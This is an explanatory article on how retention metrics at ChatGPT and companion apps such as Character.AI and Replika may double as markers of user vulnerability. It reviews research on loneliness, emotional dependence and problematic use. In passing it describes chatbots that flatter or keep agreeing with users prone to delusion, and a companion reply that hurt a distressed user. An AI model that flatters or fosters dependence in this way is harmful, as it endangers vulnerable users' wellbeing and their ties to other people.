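# When retention signals in AI products double as markers of user vulnerability

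## What companies measure and what makes a user vulnerable

A retention signal is any measured behaviour that predicts that a person will keep using a product or paying for it. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT watch these signals closely because returning users bring in most of the money. So do the makers of companion apps, which are chatbots built for friendship, romance or role-play. The best known are Replika and Character.AI. Some people come back because the product does a job well, and others because they have nobody else to talk to or have tried to stop and failed. These people can look alike in a usage log. A measurement that a company treats as a sign of commercial success may therefore also be a marker of vulnerability, meaning that it is associated with a higher risk of harm from the product and helps identify the people at risk.

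OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. Companion apps are a much smaller business but are growing fast. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts their mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2023.

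### The usage metrics

Daily active users are the people who use a product on a given day, and monthly active users are those who use it at least once in a month. Dividing the daily figure by the monthly one gives a rough measure of habit. An app with 3 million daily and 12 million monthly users has a ratio of 25%, so its average monthly user uses it about one day in four.

Thirty-day retention is the share of a group of new users who use a product 30 days after installing it. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 200 of them use it on 31 March, 30-day retention is 20%. Some companies count anyone who uses the app on day 30 or later, which gives a higher figure. Churn is the share of customers who leave in a given period, and companies usually apply it to paying customers. A service that starts the month with 10,000 subscribers and loses 800 of them has a monthly churn of 8%. Session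 length is the time from opening the product to leaving it. Because users rarely signal that they have left, analytics software normally ends a session after a period of inactivity, often 30 minutes.

All of these measures depend heavily on who is included in the average. Sherwood News reported, using data from the traffic-tracking firm Similarweb for August to October 2025, that Character.AI's visitors came 26 times a month and stayed 18 minutes in a typical session, or a little under eight hours a month. A year later the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, told a bankruptcy court that active users spend about 120 minutes a day on the platform, which would be 60 hours a month for someone active every day. Both figures may be accurate, since Similarweb counted American visitors to the website and Adams was describing 12 million monthly users worldwide. But *Character.ai loses $8m a month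 despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Adams did not say whether the average dates from before or after the company shut under-18s out of open-ended chat. Before calling a user "heavy", one has to know who the user is being compared with and how use was counted.

### How retention becomes money

The standard shortcut for what a subscriber is worth is

customer value = monthly margin ÷ monthly churn.

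Margin is what the customer pays each month minus what it costs to serve them. If margin is *m* and monthly churn is *c*, a customer who pays in the first month has a 1 − *c* chance of still paying in the second, a (1 − *c*)² chance in the third, and so on. The expected total is *m* + *m*(1 − *c*) + *m*(1 − *c*)² + …, which sums to *m*/*c*. Halving churn therefore raises a customer's value as much as doubling the margin does. For example, a customer who yields $12 a month is worth $150 if churn is 8% and $300 if churn is 4%.

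This formula leaves out the cost of acquiring the customer and values a dollar three years from now as highly as a dollar today. Discounting future income at 1% a month reduces the two values to about $135 and $242, so the conclusion still holds. The formula also assumes that all customers are equally likely to leave, which matters more. If half of the subscribers have a 14% chance of leaving each month and the other half have a 2% chance, churn in the first month is still 8%. But a customer in the first group is worth about $86 and one in the second is worth $600, so seven-eighths of the expected margin comes from people who hardly ever leave. They may be accountants who have built the tool into their work or people who cannot face an evening without it, and neither the formula nor a revenue forecast based on it distinguishes between the two.

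### How chatbots and companion apps earn money

How much a company gains from an extra minute of use depends on how it charges. If it sells advertising, a longer conversation has room for more ads, so each extra minute is profitable as long as the ads bring in more than the computing costs. If it charges a flat subscription, an extra minute adds computing costs but no direct revenue, because the company has to run the model for every reply. That minute is profitable only if it makes a customer less likely to cancel or persuades someone on a free tier to upgrade. The most profitable subscribers are those who are convinced they need the product but seldom use it. A flat subscription therefore gives a company less reason to maximise time, but the company still gains if its customers feel unable to leave.

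ChatGPT now earns money from both subscriptions and advertising. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" and said that it misaligns a user's incentives with the company's (Tubefilter, 2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) then announced ads for the free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan. The Plus and Pro plans, then priced at $20 and $200 (Fortune, 2026), were to stay free of ads. By October, ChatGPT had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December OpenAI's finance chief put annualised ad revenue at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). OpenAI also sells business plans and charges developers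 by usage.

Spread over a billion weekly users, $2 billion is about $2 per person per year, while a Plus subscriber pays $240. IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Ads* reports only about 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but keeping one subscriber from cancelling is worth far more than any number of extra minutes from a typical free user.

Ad revenue at OpenAI is also less closely tied to time spent than the simple model suggests. Most campaigns on ChatGPT use pricing per click or bidding aimed at outcomes such as a purchase, so time spent earns money mainly when it leads to one of these. When OpenAI announced the ads, it made them ineligible to appear near sensitive subjects, including mental health. A long conversation about despair should therefore earn no ad revenue directly, although it may strengthen a habit that leads to revenue later. In the same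 announcement, OpenAI pledged not to optimise for time spent, which a columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought would be harder to keep to than the promises about the ads themselves. EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* gives a reason for this doubt, which is that the strategy works only if engagement stays high. The pledge also does not cover return visits, which OpenAI tracks because it reasons that people come back to what is useful (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025).

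Companion apps sell the relationship itself. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* reports that Replika relies on subscriptions, while Character.AI lets anyone chat for free and looks for paying customers among its heaviest users. According to Sacra, Character.AI's $9.99 plan offers faster replies, priority at busy times and voice calls with characters. These features are worth most to people who use the app heavily.

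Even with users spending two hours a day on it, Character.AI lost money. In August 2026 it took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads, Rijo reports, and ran an operating loss of $8–9 million. Its computing bill averaged about $7 million a month from January to August, based on the total in PYMNTS, or roughly 58 cents per monthly user against 44 cents of revenue. The company filed for bankruptcy in October. Lawsuits over harm to users added to its costs, but the filings describe a business that was unsustainable without them, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the platform will continue under a buyer that bid just over $32 million. Engagement therefore doesn't guarantee profit, but this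 is only mildly reassuring, because a company that loses money on its average user has more reason to press its most devoted users to pay.

### Kinds of vulnerability

Heavy use alone does not show that a user is vulnerable. A freelance translator might keep a chatbot open for six hours every working day and pay for it for two years without a break. She stops work at six and has dinner with her family, and she would switch immediately to a cheaper rival that did the job as well. She is an excellent customer by every metric above, but she is not attached, dependent, lonely or in any kind of trouble.

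Attachment is an emotional bond with the AI, which users show when they seek comfort from the chatbot or call it a friend. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when OpenAI replaced one model with a less flattering one in August 2025, some users said they felt they had lost a friend. Attachment can be harmless, as when people grow fond of cars or characters in novels. Emotional dependence goes further, because the person relies on the AI for comfort so much that they become distressed when it is unavailable. Replika's users showed this some years ago, when the company began charging for erotic messages. A former OpenAI researcher told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that distraught customers wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

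Use is problematic when a person finds it hard to limit and it harms other parts of life, such as sleep, work or a marriage. It does not require affection for a character. Someone who stays up until four every night writing role-play stories, and is about to lose a job over it, may not care about any of the characters.

Loneliness and isolation are conditions of a person's social life that can exist whether or not they use a chatbot. Loneliness is the painful sense of having less or poorer company than one wants, while isolation is having few social contacts. A married person with many friends can be lonely, and someone who sees few people may be content. The distinction matters for usage data because a chatbot might ease a user's loneliness for an evening while their number of human contacts stays the same or falls.

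An acute crisis is an immediate danger, such as suicidal intent or a psychotic or manic episode, and can develop within days or hours. It may barely affect the metrics, since four messages from someone who has not opened the app for a month would count as low engagement. It can also happen to a user whose account history is ordinary. Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork, began talking to it about suicide the following March and took his own life in April.

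These conditions overlap, but a company that measures one has not measured the others. In 2025, OpenAI separately estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. Vulnerability is broader than either because it includes people who have not yet come to harm. It can be lasting, as with a disorder, or temporary, as with a bereavement. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, are among those most at risk from a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them. Most of these people will never be included in a count of crises.

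### Why a signal and vulnerability coincide

Suppose a company finds that people who open its app every night are lonelier than people who open it once a week. This could happen in three ways.

Lonely people may use the app more because it answers when nobody else does. In that case, the loneliness came before the heavy use, and a cap on use would take away a comfort without making them less lonely.

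The use may instead cause the loneliness. Someone who spends evenings with a chatbot turns down invitations, stops receiving them, and after some months has fewer friends to see. In this case, a cap on use or a design that encourages people to return to their friends should help.

The third possibility is that some other event causes both. After a breakup, a person is lonelier and has empty evenings to fill, so they open the app every night. Neither the use nor the loneliness caused the other, and both may fade as the person recovers.

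More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. A breakup can start the nightly visits, which crowd out friends, and the loss of friends can lead to more visits. Measuring usage and mood only once cannot separate these explanations, so the OpenAI and MIT finding that the heaviest users fared worst on average does not establish the cause. Following people over time helps because it shows whether the change in usage or mood came first, though an unrecorded breakup can still mislead researchers. The cleanest test is to randomly assign people to use the product more or less and compare their outcomes.

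A company that only wants to know which users to check on often doesn't need to know whether using the product is causing their trouble. Yellow-stained fingers are associated with a higher risk of lung cancer. The stains don't cause the cancer, and removing them wouldn't lower the risk, but they give a doctor reason to ask about smoking. Similarly, a sudden run of nightly sessions could be a good reason to offer someone help even if the sessions are harmless and the trouble is a divorce the company doesn't know about. The company does need to consider the cause when it chooses a remedy, because limiting the sessions helps only if they are doing some of the damage.

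A marker that doesn't cause vulnerability can also stop indicating it. If the company starts notifying every user at eleven at night, and nightly visits double among both contented and miserable users, a nightly visit becomes much weaker evidence that a user is going through a bad patch.

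## Whether heavy chatbot use goes with dependence and isolation

On average, the heaviest users of a chatbot are more emotionally dependent on it than lighter users and have less contact with other people. Most heavy users still show little sign of either problem. Much of the evidence comes from two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. The first was an analysis of how people were already using ChatGPT in late 2024, and the second was a four-week experiment with volunteers.

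### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

The researchers used a language model to label private conversations so that they didn't have to read them. They wrote 25 classifiers, each a single question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name like "honey". The model's output is yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-doubt and dependence. If one gives a positive result, the software runs the narrower classifiers linked to it, which cover things like seeking support or expressing affection. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion. The team ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations and kept only the labels.

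The labels are rough. The team checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and treats the results as broad patterns, because the model will sometimes mislabel a conversation. A positive label for dependence is also not a diagnosis, since someone can write a needy message on one bad evening and never do it again.

The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because the researchers expected speech to bring out more emotion than typing. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers gave positive results three to ten times as often for voice as for text. Each day the team identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and kept them in a group of "power users" for the rest of the study. It compared this group with a random sample of voice users. The results therefore describe heavy voice users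 and may not apply to people who type to ChatGPT all day, such as programmers.

Power users had higher rates on every classifier, and on a few, including the one for pet names, their rate was more than twice the comparison group's. The two groups differed much less in how they described themselves in an 11-question survey, which received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by a change in its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey probably missed some of the people of most interest, because it appeared only on the website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

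The team also linked survey answers to usage records, as Facebook's researchers had done. About 400 respondents held most of their conversations in English, the only language the classifiers covered. Those who called ChatGPT a friend sought support and expressed affection in a larger share of their conversations, so the classifiers seem to detect something that users recognise in themselves.

Emotional use was very unevenly spread, even among power users. The researchers ranked the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English by how often each classifier flagged their conversations. For most classifiers, most people were at or near zero, often below 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth were flagged regularly, a few of them in more than 50% of their conversations. All 6,000 were among the heaviest voice users of a product that had about 400 million weekly users, so a company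 that selected users by volume alone would mostly find people whose conversations are rarely emotional.

Among power users with at least 14 days of activity, the share of emotional conversations mostly stayed level or fell over time, although it rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives had caused the increase.

### The four-week trial

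For the experiment, the researchers recruited 2,539 people and gave them ChatGPT accounts to use for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Only 981 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three tasks and one of three versions of ChatGPT, which were text only, a voice with a distant and professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging personality than usual. Some people received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, others received a practical one, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

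Questionnaires measured four outcomes. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4, socialisation (contact with family and friends) from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and problematic use each from 1 to 5. Each score was the average of the answers to several questions.

Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required 140 minutes over the four weeks, but a small number used it for far longer. People who spent more time with it were significantly lonelier at the end and socialised less. The tenths of participants with the highest total time, about 98 people each, showed significant falls in socialisation and rises in dependence and problematic use.

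These results do not show that the extra time caused the worse outcomes, because participants chose how far to exceed the minimum. People who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations during the trial, so some of the difference existed beforehand. The team took starting scores into account, but that does not account for events during the trial, such as a breakup in the second week. The team first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so it could not detect any change in the first few days.

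On average, participants' loneliness and socialising both fell during the month. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT.

The version of ChatGPT and the type of conversation were randomised, so the trial gives stronger evidence about their effects, but the researchers' account of those effects has changed. Phang and colleagues reported that, for a given amount of use, people with either voice version were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people with text. They also reported that people assigned personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. The team also wrote a separate paper on the trial, and in the abstract of its later version they report no significant effects from the assigned conditions. They still report that people who chose to use the chatbot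 more did worse, whichever condition they were in.

There was already reason to be wary of the earlier results, because they compared people who had used ChatGPT for the same length of time, and the version of ChatGPT may itself affect how long people use it. For example, an engaging voice might keep mildly lonely people talking for 20 minutes a day, while only very lonely people would type for that long. Among the 20-minute users, the voice group would then be less lonely than the text group even if the voice had not changed anyone's loneliness. Something like this may have happened, since the engaging voice with no set task was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users.

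The trial's best-known result, that heavy users fared worst, comes from the part that was not randomised. The randomised comparison showed no clear difference after a month between people given an engaging chatbot and people given a distant one.

### Whether loneliness or heavy use comes first

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four Western countries over 12 months to see whether loneliness or social chatbot use changes first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* reports a sample of 2,149 people, of whom 979 completed all four surveys. The questions covered social use of chatbots, not total hours.

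The researchers think loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. "When people become lonelier, they seem to be more inclined to turn to AI," Dunn says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. However, the evidence for each effect comes from a different measure. Increased social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

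This mismatch has at least two possible explanations. Chatbot use might affect a passing feeling of isolation without changing a person's wider social life, at least within a year. Or one of the results might be a fluke, which is more likely when researchers try several measures in both directions. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions from them. Their study makes a two-way relationship plausible, but the evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is stronger because it rests on the more stable measure.

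*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at intensity of use, meaning how far chatting had become part of a person's daily life. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 331 were still using chatbots. Intensity was a good retention signal, as the odds of continuing were nearly twice as high for people who had scored one step higher on it at the start.

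How intensively people used Character.AI at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. But those still using it intensively after a year had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues argue that using the chatbot displaces time with other people, which would explain the lower well-being.

Their figures suggest that this effect, if it exists, is small. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) in intensity went with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in time spent with others. A rise of one standard deviation in time with others went with a rise of about 0.14 standard deviations in well-being. Multiplying the two gives a fall in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations. The second survey measured later use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show which came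 first.

### Why experiments reach different answers

The results of randomised experiments appear to conflict. Some have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), participants reported how lonely they felt immediately after talking to a companion chatbot. Talking to it helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a single 15-minute conversation was enough to reduce loneliness. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect, a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic one had the largest. People who talked to the chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and participants tended to underestimate how much it would help.

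The benefit is harder to find over a period of weeks. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had 296 first-semester university students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another first-year student, or writing short journal entries. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot reduced negative mood and expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But after the two weeks, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely.

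Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. Overall, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

In the largest experiment, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The first group ended the month lonelier and less satisfied with life, had more depressive feelings, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the total as 12,365 people and reports that participants found the conversations pleasant.

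Chatbot use can be both enjoyable and harmful because the two effects happen on different timescales. A conversation can make someone feel better right away and also be the reason they didn't call their sister. A survey taken minutes later will record the first effect, but researchers will find the second only when they ask about the person's month. This would explain why De Freitas and colleagues found relief and the French researchers did not.

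Guingrich and Graziano may have found no effect after three weeks partly because their comparison group played word games. If a chatbot does harm by taking up time that people would otherwise spend with others, ten minutes of word games will do the same harm, and the two groups will look alike. The French control group had no such task, so that experiment could detect harm from lost time. But being asked to reflect on your personal life every day might make you lonelier whether you do it with an AI or a notebook, and a comparison with ordinary life can't separate the effect of reflecting from the effect of the AI.

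Sample size also matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of *n* people each, a simple comparison needs a true difference of about

2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

With about 92 people per group, as in the word-game experiment, the smallest effect a simple comparison can reliably detect is 0.41 standard deviations. With about 6,180 per group, as in France, it is 0.05. Adjusting for starting scores lowers both figures, but the gap between them remains large. If daily chatting raises loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, a simple comparison of 183 people would detect it only about one time in ten. The word-game result is therefore good evidence against a large effect but little evidence for or against a small one.

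*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of about that size in an experiment with 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw people in person more often. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the block ended.

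About 84% of these participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Some reported that, without it, they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help, such as getting a recipe from a family member. People may therefore lose some human contact even when their chatbot conversations have no emotional content, and none of the classifiers on OpenAI's platform would detect this.

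The result has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group earned an $80 bonus for complying while the one-day group earned less than $6. More people dropped out of the one-day group. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes anyone who felt unable to do without it. The block had no significant effect on participants' emotional state or broader well-being. Still, adding AI conversations in France raised loneliness and removing AI in the United States lowered it, as one would expect if AI use raises loneliness slightly.

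Effects probably also differ between people. First-year students live among hundreds of potential friends, so time with a chatbot may displace more human contact for them than for someone who rarely has visitors. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* describes South Korean students whose loneliness fell by an average of 15% over four weeks with a social chatbot. A fall over time is weak evidence by itself. Loneliness also fell among the participants in OpenAI's trial, and nobody knows whether it would have fallen without ChatGPT.

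Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. This finding is a correlation, and people in more distress may seek more support. It is still a reason not to assume that a chatbot is harmless to someone who has nobody else.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks by an international group of experts, described the evidence on companions as mixed. Some studies linked heavy use to loneliness and dependence, while others found relief or no measurable effect. The review also concluded that existing vulnerabilities tend to lead to heavier use, and found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. It appeared in February 2026, before the French experiment and the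 one that blocked AI assistants. Those two experiments make a small average effect on loneliness more likely than it seemed then. Neither tested whether chatbots cause a mental disorder, so the review's conclusion on that point still stands.

### What hours of use can reveal

Total hours of use can help a company find users in difficulty. In OpenAI's trial, dependence and problematic use rose most among the people who used ChatGPT longest, so a company that surveys its heaviest users should find more people in difficulty than if it surveyed the same number at random. Hours can also help predict who will stay, if they correlate with the intensity that Zhang and colleagues measured.

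But daily hours are a poor guide to who would benefit from using a chatbot less. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that blocking AI did more for people who had been spending more time on it each day; the estimated difference was practically zero (0.002 standard deviations). The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines, including ones that once involved other people. Participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates could hide a real relationship between use and benefit. Even so, the result gives little support for limiting only the heaviest users.

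Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes reached a similar conclusion about companion chatbots. In their survey of 404 regular users, the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but the size of a person's social network, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and problematic use helped to explain it. A usage log doesn't directly record how many friends someone has. It also doesn't record why they opened the app, although *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) treats motives as a possible early sign of trouble.

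Continued use is not in itself a sign of harm either. In the experiment with first-year students, those who had texted another student were the most likely to continue afterwards, and they were the only group whose loneliness had fallen. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that, four weeks after the experiment by Guingrich and Graziano, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion chatbot.

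A change in how much someone uses a chatbot may be more informative than their total use. In the year-long survey, even small increases in social chatbot use predicted more loneliness, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The French participants had to hold only one personal conversation a day, yet they ended the month lonelier than the control group. A company watching for unusually long hours would have had no reason to notice most of them, but it would flag a contented translator who works with a chatbot all day.

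## Purpose and attachment compared with amount of use

Trouble controlling AI use is more closely related to what people use AI for than to how often they use it. The most direct evidence comes from *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026). In August 2025, the researchers surveyed 114 adults who had taken part in an experiment a year earlier. Some had talked to an AI about social and emotional subjects for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while others had carried on as usual. The two groups no longer differed measurably by the time of the survey, so the researchers analysed them together.

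### Emotional purpose and frequency of use

The researchers measured problematic use with ten statements about behaviors such as losing sleep, hiding how much one uses AI and putting off necessary tasks. Participants rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers measured emotional purpose with two other ratings, of whether people used AI "to overcome certain difficulties" and "to manage my feelings". They measured how often each person used their main AI product on an eight-step scale from never to several times a day.

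Problematic use correlated more strongly with emotional purpose (0.69) than with frequency of use (0.44). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so emotional purpose accounts for 48% of the variation in problematic use and frequency accounts for 19%.

These shares overlap because people who use AI to manage their feelings also tend to use it more often (a correlation of 0.47). Based on the three correlations, frequency and purpose together account for about 49% of the variation in problematic use. That is 30 percentage points more than frequency accounts for alone, but less than two points more than purpose accounts for alone. A company that already knew which customers used its product to manage their feelings would therefore learn very little more about problematic use from how often they opened it.

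The researchers also had answers from August 2024 about whether people used AI to escape problems, for company, for entertainment or for practical help. People with stronger motives of any kind reported more problematic use a year later. To see what might connect the two, the researchers multiplied the associations along two possible paths, one through emotional purpose and one through frequency of use. People whose overall motivation was one standard deviation stronger scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on emotional purpose a year later. Among equally motivated people, each additional standard deviation of emotional purpose was associated with 0.55 standard deviations more problematic use, which gives an indirect effect of 0.32 (0.58 × 0.55). The indirect effect through frequency was 0.10 (0.33 × 0.29). The total association between motivation and problematic use was about 0.54, so the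 path through emotional purpose accounts for about 60% of it and the path through frequency for 18%.

This pattern held even for people who had wanted AI for getting things done. They reported more problematic use later, but emotional purpose accounted for almost all of that association. Someone who signs up for help with spreadsheets may later talk to the AI about a divorce, and asking about motives at sign-up would not reveal that.

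### How well the comparison holds up

With 114 people, both correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.58 for frequency and from about 0.58 to 0.78 for emotional purpose. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap between them, because a standard test for two correlations from the same sample gives a *t* value of about 3.5, and values above 2 usually count as significant.

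A bigger problem is that participants reported their purpose and their problematic use in the same survey, so the "indirect effect" assumes an order that nobody observed. A person who has lost sleep and fallen out with a partner over their AI use may then turn to the AI for comfort. A fairer comparison uses motivation and frequency of use as measured in 2024. Overall motivation in August 2024 had a correlation of 0.55 with problematic use a year later, while frequency of use in June 2024 had a correlation of only 0.22. This also favours motives over amount of use, although nobody measured problematic use in 2024, and some participants may already have had a problem then.

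One of the ten statements about problematic use also overlaps with the question about purpose. It concerns turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is almost the same as using it "to manage my feelings", so some of the 0.69 comes from asking the same thing twice. But when the researchers dropped that statement and repeated the analysis, the indirect effects through emotional purpose were still between 0.22 and 0.35. The result also doesn't seem to come from people who agree with survey statements regardless of content. Such people would also have agreed that they used AI because of social pressure, and that purpose had a correlation of only 0.20 with problematic use.

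Frequency of use may matter more than the measured correlation indicates. The top step of the scale, several times a day, includes both a person who looks up recipes at lunch and dinner and one who talks to a companion until dawn. The measure also relies on memory and ignores session length, and such coarse measurement makes a correlation look weaker than it is. For the true correlation to reach 0.69, random error would have to make up about 60% of the variation in people's answers about frequency, which is a lot but not impossible for a single question. Comparing the survey answers with usage logs would show whether the error is that large.

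Only seven of the 114 participants scored above the neutral midpoint on problematic use, and people who did not return for the follow-up were more likely to have reported a mental health condition (74% against 47%). The study therefore shows what distinguishes slightly problematic use from none, and severe cases may look different. Neither loneliness nor a mental health condition at the start predicted problematic use, though the study could easily have missed a modest effect with so few participants. Age was the only personal characteristic tested that predicted problematic use, with older participants reporting more.

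### Attachment in donated conversations

Researchers can also look for signs of trouble in what people write to a chatbot. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults. It excluded conversations that were purely role-play, because a character's heartbreak is not reliable evidence about the person typing it. By coincidence, this also left 114 cases.

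The researchers' taxonomy has two parts. The first lists 14 behaviours that may point to emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens a person's judgement. Examples are treating the AI as a real companion, telling it about one's private life, letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified and becoming upset when its personality changes. The second lists 35 harms, from sadness and loss of independence to damaged relationships. Three to five people labelled each conversation, and a label stood only if most of them agreed. A harm counted only if the conversation linked it to the AI, so grief over a divorce did not count unless talking to the chatbot had made it worse.

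At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), and an observable harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). Even if all 12 were among the 72, five out of six conversations with a sign of overreliance would contain no observable harm. If a company warned every user who showed any sign of attachment, most of the people it warned would seem to be fine.

Part of the gap exists because the first list is so broad. The list includes both telling a chatbot that your parents have been fighting and calling it a friend as behaviours related to overreliance. Treating the AI as a real companion was the most widespread sign, found in 58 of the 72 conversations, but this is what companion apps are for. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this sign is weak evidence by itself.

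The gap would probably be smaller if conversations recorded more of people's lives, because a missed shift or a neglected friend appears in a chat only if the user mentions it. People who donate their conversations may also differ from those who never would. For both reasons, the 10.5% cannot be used to estimate how many companion users come to harm.

The harms vary in seriousness, and most were passing emotions such as sadness or anger. One man told his Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it replied by asking his name. The study counts his anger as a harm, but a better reply would have prevented it however attached he was. "Dependency" is also on the list of harms and accounts for 19 of the 117 instances, so it often appears alongside emotional dependence partly because of how the two are defined. A single conversation can also contain both harm and help. One woman told her companion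 that it had helped keep her alive and that she felt guilty for not spending enough time with it.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a company should look for behaviours that recur and combine, such as treating the AI as a companion while also deferring to its judgement and turning away from other people. The uneven spread of these behaviours gives the argument some support. Fewer than one in ten user messages showed any of them, and five conversations accounted for 61% of those that did. But the study cannot show that such combinations lead to harm. It included only 12 cases of harm, and half of the 63 people whose records had usable times had a chat history spanning less than three hours. Spotting an escalating pattern would take weeks or months of conversation.

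### Companionship, confiding and human support

A larger survey, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), directly compared purpose and intensity of use among 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chats. The same team later ran the year-long follow-up of Character.AI users.

More intensive users reported higher well-being, by 0.27 points for each standard deviation of intensity. At the same intensity, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than people who used them mainly for entertainment, work or curiosity. A company that looked only at intensity would see its most intensive users doing well and might overlook the lower well-being of companionship users. However, the intensity scale combined time per day and number of chatbots with five questions about emotional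 connection and daily routine, so it may partly measure enthusiasm.

Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship and lower well-being was stronger among intensive users. For people with other purposes, each standard deviation of intensity went with a well-being score 0.30 higher. For companionship users, the figure was 0.30 − 0.31, or almost zero. Heavy companionship users were thus no worse off than light ones, and the gap widened because well-being rose with intensity among the other users.

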